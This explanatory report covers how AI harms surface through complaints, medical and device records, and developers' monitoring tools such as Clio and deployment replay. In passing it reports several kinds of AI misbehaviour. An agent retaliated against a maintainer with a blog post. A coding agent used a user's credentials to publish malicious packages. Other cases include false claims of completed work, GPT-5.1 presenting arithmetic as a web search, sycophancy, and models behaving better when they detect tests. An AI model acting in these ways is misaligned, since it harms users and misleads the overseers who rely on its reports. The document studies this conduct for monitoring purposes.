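App store reviews are short, public and dated, and they often come from ordinary customers who would not join a forum. Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika posted on Google Play from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short reviews, which lacked context, and those longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words), to save money on processing by a language model. They then used a program that detects negative feeling to narrow the set to 35,105. GPT-3.5 classified 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and two people rejected 240 of them, leaving 800.

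Dropping the long reviews to save resources probably removed some of the most informative ones. In 317 of the 800 complaints, the reviewer gave too little detail to show what had happened. Nobody checked the roughly 34,000 reviews that the model did not flag, apart from a trial set of 500, so the true number of complaints may be higher.

Anyone counting complaints of this kind each month would have had a signal before journalists did. The complaints began when the app came out in 2017, several years before the press took an interest, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022. The paper's text gives the year as 2023, but its data end before then. In the peak month, Luka, the company behind Replika, extended a feature for erotic selfies to male avatars. The chatbot's behaviour made headlines shortly afterwards. The app received about 2,000 reviews a month on average, so if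 December was typical, the peak amounted to perhaps sixty complaints, compared with a monthly average of eleven.

Complaints fell sharply after Italy's data-protection authority intervened and Luka restricted the sexual features, so an outsider can also use reviews to get some idea of whether a fix has worked. But reviews can't show what the chatbot actually wrote, and a system that people use at work or through a website may have no reviews.

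### Regulators' complaint files and device reports

Anyone can complain to a regulator, including people who have never used the product. A complaint normally has a date, a product name and a free-text account. But the complainant has to know which regulator is responsible, and the public may not see the complaint for months, as with the Utah mother's complaint to the FTC.

Medical devices have a stricter system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database, called MAUDE, of events in which a device may have harmed somebody or malfunctioned dangerously. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, manufacturers, distributors and facilities such as hospitals must report these events, and doctors and patients can choose to. Most mandatory reports from manufacturers are due within 30 days, and urgent ones within five. Each report has fields for the device, manufacturer, date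 and type of event, and space for a written description.

Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two product types, an instrument that identifies microbes and the glucose meter mentioned above, accounted for 594 of the reports. (In the paper's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but in its table the four largest product types account for only 82%.) The researchers warn against concluding that these products are worse than others. The manufacturers may be unusually conscientious about reporting, and MAUDE has no usage figures for the devices.

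An analyst looking for a cluster of similar events in one hospital or one month needs to know where and when each event happened, but the place was missing from all 943 reports and the date from 32%. In 73%, nothing showed whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The categories were also unreliable. Two reports recorded a death, but neither written account gave any sign that the device had contributed.

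In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well such reports coincide with recalls, following 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish through regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices.

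Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices, after a median of 458 days on the market. They recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (about 27%) and 22 of the 826 without one (2.7%). Reports and notices were therefore associated with recalls, but about half of the recalls involved devices that had neither in these sources. Some reports may exist under names that the study's search did not match. The study also did not establish whether each report came before or after the recall, so the 27% does not measure how often reports gave early warning.

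### Patients' medical records

A medical record can reveal harm to someone who never complains, and a clinician writes it at the time. But it describes the illness, and includes the AI only if somebody brings it up. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and delusions of grandeur. Her chatbot use came to light only because her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which the chatbot suggested, among other things, that she had supernatural powers. Without the phone, her file would have looked like those of other patients with sudden psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, adds that some people tell their psychiatrist they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

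Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study of nearly 54,000 patients of one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The team searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and agreed that 38 patients had possibly suffered harm. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms.

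The figure of 38 patients out of 54,000 does not show how common the harm is, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search missed every note that used another product's name. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks that many more cases went undetected. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff, so publicity can affect the records. The study also cannot show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

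The researchers already suspected chatbots and had to choose their search keywords in advance. Their reading of the notes was more open-ended because they recorded whatever kind of harm the notes described, including eating disorders, which had played little part in the public discussion of delusions.

### Logs of systems that agents touch

An AI agent that books, codes or browses leaves traces on other people's computers. Logs on those computers immediately record exact times, requests and account names. The people who run the website or service read these logs, and they may mistake the agent's activity for spam, as in the wiki case.

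Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe two software cases. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Code platforms keep a public record of contributions and rejections, so other people could follow most of what had happened. The record did not include the agent's instructions, so others learned that nobody had explicitly told it to behave this way only when its owner published them.

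In the other case, a coding agent obtained a user's credentials and published malicious packages on NPM, a public registry from which programmers download code. The registry's log would presumably have attributed the packages to the user, whose account the agent was using. Such logs can reveal damage quickly but mislead people about who or what caused it. They also don't record harm that stays within a private conversation.

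### Databases built from the news

Incident databases come last in this sequence because they depend on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that volunteers submit only a small fraction of published stories to the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all of these are in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, because one volunteer may have added most of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) similarly notes that news-based collections over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

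Trends in these databases are also ambiguous. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that recorded incidents grew by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and that Atherton, who edits the database, attributes part of the growth to closer media attention. But coverage can also fade as AI becomes routine, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this growing under-reporting probably far outweighs the extra attention. Booth also reports that the AI's developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. The victim of a deepfake scam doesn't know which program made the video, for example, so a cluster of harms from a single tool could go unrecognised.

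The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers, a process described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard.

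Next, another model uses three articles from different outlets to write a title, a summary and labels such as country and type of harm. To avoid duplicates, the software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the ten closest summaries already in the monitor, and a language model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor opens a new entry. The OECD's page gives the output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and about 30 in another.

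Unlike a search for clusters, this grouping combines many articles about one event. An unforeseen failure is more likely to consist of many small events, each with one article or none. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and a later article will probably start a separate entry, so one long-running story can look like several incidents.

The Danish study shows how long the whole route can take. The OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), is dated 23 February 2026, more than eight months after the last clinical note in the study. The earliest note was from 2022. The entry also overstates the finding. According to the monitor's automatic explanation, chatbot use directly led to worse illness, a causal claim that the researchers explicitly declined to make.

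### The channels compared

Only the deadline for device reports comes from a rule. The other delays are rough estimates from the cases and studies above.

| Channel | Whom it represents | Delay | What the record contains | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons and support tickets | Current users who expect a complaint to help | Seconds to days | A rating or complaint, which the operator can link to the conversation and model version | Harm to non-users; harmful answers that users like |
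| Social media and forums | People who enjoy posting, relatives, technology professionals | Minutes to months | A story, often with a screenshot that the poster chose | Dull, embarrassing or confidential failures |
| App reviews | Ordinary customers with strong feelings | Days to weeks | Date, star rating and a few words | Failures of systems without an app; anything that takes long to explain |
| Regulators' complaint files | Anyone who knows which regulator to contact | Weeks, and often months more until publication | Date, product and free text | Harms too small to seem worth an official complaint |
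| Device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals, some doctors and patients | Up to 30 days for most manufacturers' reports, longer until publication | Product, type of event and description, with many blanks | Poor performance that shows only across many patients |
| Medical records | Patients in treatment | Months to years before anyone searches them | Symptoms and dates; the AI only if someone mentions it | Harm to people who never see a doctor |
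| Logs of outside systems | Owners of sites and services that agents use | Immediate, if someone looks | Times, requests and account names, but not the agent's instructions | Harm within private conversations |
| News-based databases | People whose story interests a journalist | Days to years | A summary of press coverage | Routine, gradual and local harms |

A sudden fault in a chatbot will probably appear first in the operator's own user feedback, and outsiders will see it on social media within hours. Slow harm to a vulnerable person is more likely to appear first in a relative's forum post, and misbehaviour by an agent in a log kept by someone other than the operator. No single organisation has access to all of these sources, and an operator that monitors only its own feedback buttons will have to hear about the slow harm and the agent's misbehaviour from other people.

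### Harms that produce no complaint

All eight channels depend on someone noticing something odd, but an unfairly rejected loan applicant cannot see how the system treated others. A patient whose scan a program misread may not even learn that a program was involved. Evidence of these failures appears only when someone compares many outcomes.

Babic and colleagues explain why with a diagnostic tool that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool has not necessarily failed, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, the tool is clearly faulty. No single patient or doctor could have reported this, because each saw only one unremarkable case.

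An average can hide the same fault in a smaller group. Suppose the tool gives each of 1,000 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 800 of them are, so its predictions look perfect overall. But 738 of the 900 patients in one ethnic group are ill (82%), compared with only 62 of the other 100 (62%). The tool overstates the smaller group's risk by 18 percentage points, and some patients in that group will have treatment they do not need. To find this, an analyst needs each patient's prediction, eventual diagnosis and ethnic group, and has to think of comparing the groups.

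Some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it rejected would have. It can still compare accepted borrowers across districts. If those from one district repay far more reliably than the others, the bank's software may have applied a stricter standard to applicants there. The districts may also differ in how many very safe applicants they have, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove unfair treatment.

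Comparing reports from before and after a change works when the date of the change is known. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons guide instruments during sinus operations. It had been on the market about three years when its maker, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. According to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. That is a rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25.

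Unlike the misread scans, these events did produce reports, but no single report could show that the device had become less safe after the update. That suspicion arose only when the reports were compared across dates, and it is still unconfirmed. The counts are not adjusted for the number of operations, so a ninefold increase in use would explain them equally well, and surgeons may be quicker to report a problem when they know a device contains AI. As Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes, such reports may be incomplete, and the FDA does not collect them to determine causes. Two patients who had strokes have sued and blame the AI. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replies that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

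Comparing sites would help to separate these explanations. Suppose one hospital installs an update in January and a similar hospital waits until June. In the spring, complications rise from 4 to 9 per 1,000 operations at the first hospital and from 4 to 5 at the second. Whatever affected both hospitals, such as a change in the patients or in the rules for recording complications, probably accounts for an increase of about 1 per 1,000. The update is the obvious candidate for the other 4, unless something else changed at the first hospital in the same months. The comparison requires both hospitals to count complications in the same way and to record which version of the software each surgeon used.

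## How can a developer search its own conversations without knowing what to look for?

A developer that stores its users' conversations can search them for signs of failure without waiting for complaints. These signs may appear even in conversations where the user noticed nothing wrong. But people send a popular assistant millions of messages a day, more than any staff could read. Since late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several methods that use language models to read them.

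### How Clio sorts conversations

The best documented of these systems is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. Each run starts with a sample of conversations, either chosen at random or narrowed by a model to one subject, such as elections.

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation. Each answer is a "facet". The main question is what the user wanted overall, and the model answers in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
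2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
3. An algorithm, k-means, divides the embeddings into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
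4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from a group and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a name and a short description that fit the first set but not the second.
5. The software drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
6. A model proposes broader headings, merges duplicates and assigns each group to the heading that fits best. It repeats this until there are a few dozen headings at the top and thousands of groups at the bottom.

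Staff browse the result as a tree or a map, which they can colour by another facet, such as language. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because a spammer could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

Tamkin and colleagues call these groups clusters. None of these steps compares a cluster's size with a baseline. Most clusters are ordinary uses, such as debugging code or writing emails, and an analyst has to decide which ones look strange.

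### How accurate the sorting is

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making drugs, it got 84% right. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects explains part of the drop and also made the test conversations worse. People who checked the summaries of 200 real conversations judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some out.

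These are good results for sorting, but the 94% is little evidence that Clio can discover new failures. The researchers had given it the 20 correct headings and measured only whether it put conversations under the right one, and nobody has such headings for an unforeseen failure. When Clio had to write its own headings for the same material, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". A new failure could go unnoticed under a heading like that, just as it can in a broad category on a complaint form.

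### What Anthropic found with it

Clio's most convincing results have been in finding coordinated abuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to an automated spam network, and banned them. Conversations in another group used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their requests together because they meant much the same thing.

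Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its existing classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 on how worrying they were, from 1 to 5. Anthropic then compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Among the exceptions, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing the fighting strength of monsters. They had also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about role-play without ethical limits.

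Nobody had to suspect monsters or CVs in advance, so this is open-ended monitoring in a fairly strict sense. Anthropic also ran Clio to look for unknown problems after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections. The election runs turned up a range of harmless uses and some groups of conversations that staff examined further. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was general campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. All the published examples concern what users were doing or what classifiers got wrong, and none is a previously unknown fault in Claude's own answers.

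### Why topics are easier to group than failures

One reason is that the groups depend on what the model is asked to summarize. If it notes what each user wanted, the conversations will be grouped by task. When the assistant in the earlier example claims to have booked appointments that it hasn't, one summary will mention a dentist and another a restaurant, but neither will mention the failure. Each failed conversation will therefore be grouped with successful ones about the same subject.

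The analyst can ask a different question, such as what the assistant did wrong, to bring the failure into the summary. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to criticise every conversation will find a fault, however small, in each one, so the results will greatly overstate how often things go wrong. It recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first. The instructions for naming groups add to the exaggeration because they slightly favour names that clearly describe harm.

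A poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic had let three outside research teams put their own questions to Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, with each team studying about 250,000 conversations from spring 2026. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still failed on Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic removed all the results of one question from a team's data because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made the descriptions misleading.

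### Starting from users who become unhappy

OpenAI has tried to group failures directly. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, starts from the idea that people react when an assistant lets them down, even if they don't complain. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then checks whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change. It quotes the evidence and rates the problem's severity from 0 to 7. Models group the problems only after this diagnosis.

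In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish some work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The fault became obvious only when the user reported that all the data was gone. A third user had felt an earthquake, but ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and insisted that there had been none nearby. A system that recorded only what users wanted would have categorized these conversations as project work, spreadsheets and natural disasters, without recording the failures.

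Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful clue, but searching only these conversations could miss most violations. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of all violations. Searching by mood is particularly unsuited to finding sycophancy and delusions that the user enjoys, since these may well improve the user's mood.

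As a check, Sheahan compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without being told what to expect, the judges found that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. The findings matched what users and OpenAI had already said. This is good evidence that the judges detect real differences, but because those differences were already known, it can't show how many unknown ones the judges would miss. Stronger models were better judges, and in Sheahan's view even o1, a leading model at the end of 2024, was not good enough.

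### Replaying old conversations with a new model

These methods find a failure after it has reached users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for failures before release. Researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Other models grade the replacements for known kinds of bad behaviour and search for new kinds. After release, the researchers grade real answers in the same way and compare the results with the simulated ones. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the full paper, gives the narrowness of fixed test sets as one reason for the method.

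OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions of how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the models it studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might have been 15 or about 7. The worst predictions were wrong by a factor of about ten. When a behaviour's frequency changed substantially with a new model, replay predicted the change much better than OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

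The search for new kinds of behaviour produced one discovery, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and presented this as a search. It may have done this because training had rewarded it for appearing to search. No test for the behaviour existed, so it fits the definition of an unforeseen failure well. The old conversations did not have to contain it, because the new model produced it when answering them.

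The evidence is retrospective, however. OpenAI says that its automated audit *would have* found calculator hacking before release, and that this was the only new misbehaviour it identified in the conversations it studied. That count leaves out any failure that the audits missed both before and after release. The method also depends on graders that can recognise a bad answer. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o used real conversations too, but no part of it counted flattery as a fault.

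Models can often recognise tests that researchers write, and may behave better during them. Replay has the advantage of looking more like real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they use tools that can alter files or websites. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools and gave it the original record, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. A model that tried to distinguish the simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its own employees' coding agents this way to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave. For chatbots, OpenAI replays only a single answer, so harm that builds up over weeks of conversation would be difficult to see.

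Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five of its models and graded the answers in 19 categories. The average error was a factor of 2.44, larger than the 1.75 for recent private conversations but small enough to notice a large change.

### Describing how two sets of transcripts differ

Replay gives a researcher two sets of answers to the same prompts. A simple way to compare them is to have a language model describe the difference between the answers in each of many pairs, then summarise or group the descriptions to find the most common differences. The descriptions are in plain words, and nobody has to supply categories. But the model has to read everything again for each new comparison, which becomes expensive, and it tends to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning".

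*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper method. A language model internally represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, none of which means much on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert this list into a much longer one that is nearly all zeros but keeps enough information to reconstruct the original. The few nonzero numbers often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as dogs or an apologetic tone. A language model labels each number by comparing passages where it is nonzero with passages where it is zero.

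Jiang and colleagues ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of which model had written it. Its autoencoder has about 61,500 labelled concepts, and the software records which of them become active anywhere in each text. For each concept, it then takes the share of texts containing that concept in the set of interest and subtracts the highest share in any comparison set. A language model turns the concepts with the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, and another model checks each hypothesis against every text.

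With this method, the researchers found that xAI's Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. They also found that LLaVA-Next, which other developers made by further training an older model, sometimes inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers. This looks much more like a malfunction than Grok-4's behaviour does. The researchers also searched the training data of a model called Tulu 3 for concepts that unexpectedly occurred together, and discovered that maths questions in a particular format made the model add "I hope it is correct". Hypotheses from the autoencoder corresponded to larger differences than those from the simple approach, which also cost two to eight times as much.

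The method can also group texts by a chosen property. For example, an analyst who keeps only the concepts related to tone will get groups based on tone instead of topic, which partly solves the difficulty with Clio. But the analyst has to choose the property, and the list of concepts is fixed, although it is very long and no person wrote it. A failure that matches none of the concepts could go unseen or be split among many of them. The company that supplied the autoencoder had also removed many concepts related to harm, which is a serious gap for safety work. A difference is also not necessarily a failure, since a good assistant should often ask for clarification.

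### From a pattern to a measured rate

Once an analyst has noticed a pattern, someone has to define it and count how often it occurs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) did this for sycophancy. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier found about 38,000 in which somebody wanted advice about their own life. Anthropic sorted these into nine subjects and had a model judge whether Claude had been sycophantic, using written criteria that included whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position under pressure and gave praise that was deserved.

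Sycophancy appeared in 9% of advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so they accounted for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones, or about a third. Anthropic therefore chose to work on relationships first, although the rate for spirituality was higher.

The researchers then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. People disagreed with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people disagreed with it and 9% of those where they didn't. (The 18% and 9% rates imply about 10% overall, so they may not cover exactly the same conversations.) Anthropic collected the ways people had pressed Claude, such as giving it a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create fictional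 scenarios for training its next models.

Anthropic tested those models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had given in. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models.

Sycophancy was already a known problem by 2026. The new information was where it was concentrated and what provoked it, which an operator tracking only the overall 9% rate would have missed. The rates depend on the decisions of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people could check only a small number of them.

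### How rare a failure can be

Suppose a failure affects one conversation in 100,000. A sample of a million conversations will contain about ten cases, give or take three. Anthropic does not publish the minimum size for a group. If it were 50, the software would discard these ten cases even if it had grouped them perfectly.

| Conversations affected | Expected cases in a sample of 1 million | Sample needed to expect 50 cases | Cost at Clio's 2024 prices |
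|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | $24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 500,000 | $244 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 million | $2,440 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50 million | $24,400 |

A large developer could afford any of these, so money is not the main obstacle. The table assumes that all the cases form a group of their own, which is unlikely. If the ten cases were instead in an ordinary group of 1,000 conversations, the model that names the group would read summaries of only 50 of them, and there is a 60% chance that it would see none of the ten. If it did see one, it would probably still choose a name that fitted the other 49.

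Replay has a similar limit. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. An operator with 100 million conversations a week would still have ten such failures every week.

Filtering conversations first can help. If a filter kept 1% of conversations but half of those with the one-in-100,000 failure, it would reduce 100 million conversations to a million, including 500 cases of the failure. A random sample of a million would include about ten. Sheahan's search for worsening mood is one such filter. But somebody has to guess what an unknown failure will look like, and the filter removes the failures that don't fit the guess.

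Timing is another limitation. The samples in the Clio paper each cover one to three weeks, and the outside studies of 2026 also used fixed periods. Clio's display can show which groups are growing, so continuous monitoring is technically possible, but neither company has published a test of how quickly such monitoring would detect a new failure or how many false alarms it would raise. Weeks are also difficult to compare. If k-means runs afresh on each batch, the boundaries between groups move, and a group can grow even though users are doing nothing new. Keeping the old boundaries makes the counts comparable, but the software then has to put a new kind of conversation into the nearest old group.

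These analyses leave out some conversations. OpenAI's replay excludes ChatGPT users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and Anthropic's published results exclude business customers. If a company used Claude to write up doctors' appointments and the notes were often wrong, these analyses would contain no examples of the errors.

### What happens to users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to a company searching those conversations, even if only software reads them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users will find Clio invasive and that others could misuse such a tool to undermine civil liberties. A system that can find spammers without anyone specifying what they sell could presumably also find people planning a protest.

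Anthropic removes private details at several stages. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model judged that about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions contained information that could identify a person or small group. This is encouraging, but if groups averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, the test covered only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

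The protections are also weaker when Anthropic looks for abuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees cannot access raw conversations, but this describes how Clio is used to study general patterns. In safety investigations, Clio runs without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. This makes sense for banning spammers, but it also lets those staff see groups that the minimum would hide. Users have to rely on Anthropic's internal controls to keep such access rare.

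Outside privacy tests have given mixed results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that privacy researchers at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions it was about to publish, and had failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations, that someone who tampers with the input can defeat Clio's layers of protection and expose private information. Anthropic considers such tampering possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that only a formal guarantee, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's conversation can affect the output, would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees and found them hard to apply to written descriptions, although at least one newer system, Urania, offers them.

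Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies by outside researchers. That will protect users better but hide more failures. If the minimum rose from 50 conversations to 500, researchers would need a sample of 50 million conversations instead of 5 million to expect to see a failure that affects one in 100,000.

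## How can a new pattern be found in free-text complaints?

Users can describe a failure in their own words even when no form has a category for it, but somebody still has to notice that several people are describing the same new problem. Some of the most carefully tested methods for doing this come from hospital emergency departments, where a nurse types a short note about each arriving patient's main problem. Many hospitals send these notes to the local health department every day. Health departments usually sort them into syndromes, which are fixed categories such as respiratory or stomach illness. These categories lump new illnesses together with others or split their cases across categories, much as complaint forms do with new AI failures. Some researchers therefore look for unusual groups of notes without using syndromes, a method they call presyndromic surveillance.

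### Flagging new words

The simplest method is to count words. A program compares how often each word appears in recent notes and in notes from an earlier period, then flags words that are new or suddenly more frequent. This can work well if the problem has a distinctive name. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, epidemiologists reading the notes by hand saw more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen". Patients whose usual clinics had closed were going to emergency departments instead, and the health department created a new category for people who needed medication.

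In daily use, typing errors overwhelm the method with false alarms. *Pre-syndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* lists sixty variants of "vomit" and "vomiting", such as "vomiitng" and "vopmiting", each of which appeared more than 15 times in six years of New York notes. The program looks for words that have never appeared in the data, so it picks up each of these variants the first time a nurse types it. A spell checker removes many of these errors but not unusual abbreviations. In complaints about chatbots, slang, jokes and the names of new models would probably cause similar false alarms.

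Counting individual words also misses new combinations of common words. In the earlier example of an assistant that claims to have booked appointments, "booked", "appointment" and "never" may already be common in the operator's complaints. Thirty more complaints would hardly change the count for any of these words, even if almost no earlier complaint had contained all three.

### Topics that leave out the familiar

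*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a method called multidimensional semantic scan. The method starts with a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same notes. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. One topic might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea", even though nobody specified that these words belong together.

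To learn the topics, the software first assigns every word in every note to a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are already common in that note and in which that word is also common. Words that occur together gradually collect in the same topics.

The method first learns 25 topics from historical notes to represent the usual business of an emergency department. It then fits 50 topics to the notes from the last three hours. Of these, 25 are the historical topics, which are frozen, and the other 25, called emerging topics, can change. A note about a cough fits one of the frozen topics well, so the model assigns most of its words to that topic. The emerging topics capture words and combinations that fit the frozen ones poorly. Finally, the software assigns each note to its most probable topic and looks for clusters among the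 emerging topics only.

*Detecting previously unseen outbreaks with novel symptom patterns* (Liu and Neill, 2011) tested an early version of semantic scan by adding invented outbreaks to real emergency records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Three variants of semantic scan took 5.3 to 6.4 days to detect an outbreak in which patients' noses turned green. The usual method, which uses fixed categories, took 10.9 days on average to detect outbreaks that fitted none of its categories. But for 55 kinds of outbreak that did fit a category, the usual method took 5.0 days and semantic scan took 6.9 to 7.7. A health department that replaced its categories with semantic scan would have detected familiar illnesses about two days later.

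### Scoring every possible group

A new illness may affect only one hospital or one age group, so the software counts the notes on each emerging topic for many groups of patients. A group can cover the last one, two or three hours, one hospital or all of them, any continuous age range, and men, women or both.

Nobles and colleagues calculate each group's baseline as the midpoint of two averages from the previous 28 days, one for the same hour of the day and one for all other hours. If a hospital normally gets 0.8 notes an hour on some topic at this time of the morning and 0.2 an hour during the rest of the day, the baseline is 0.5 an hour, or 1.5 over three hours.

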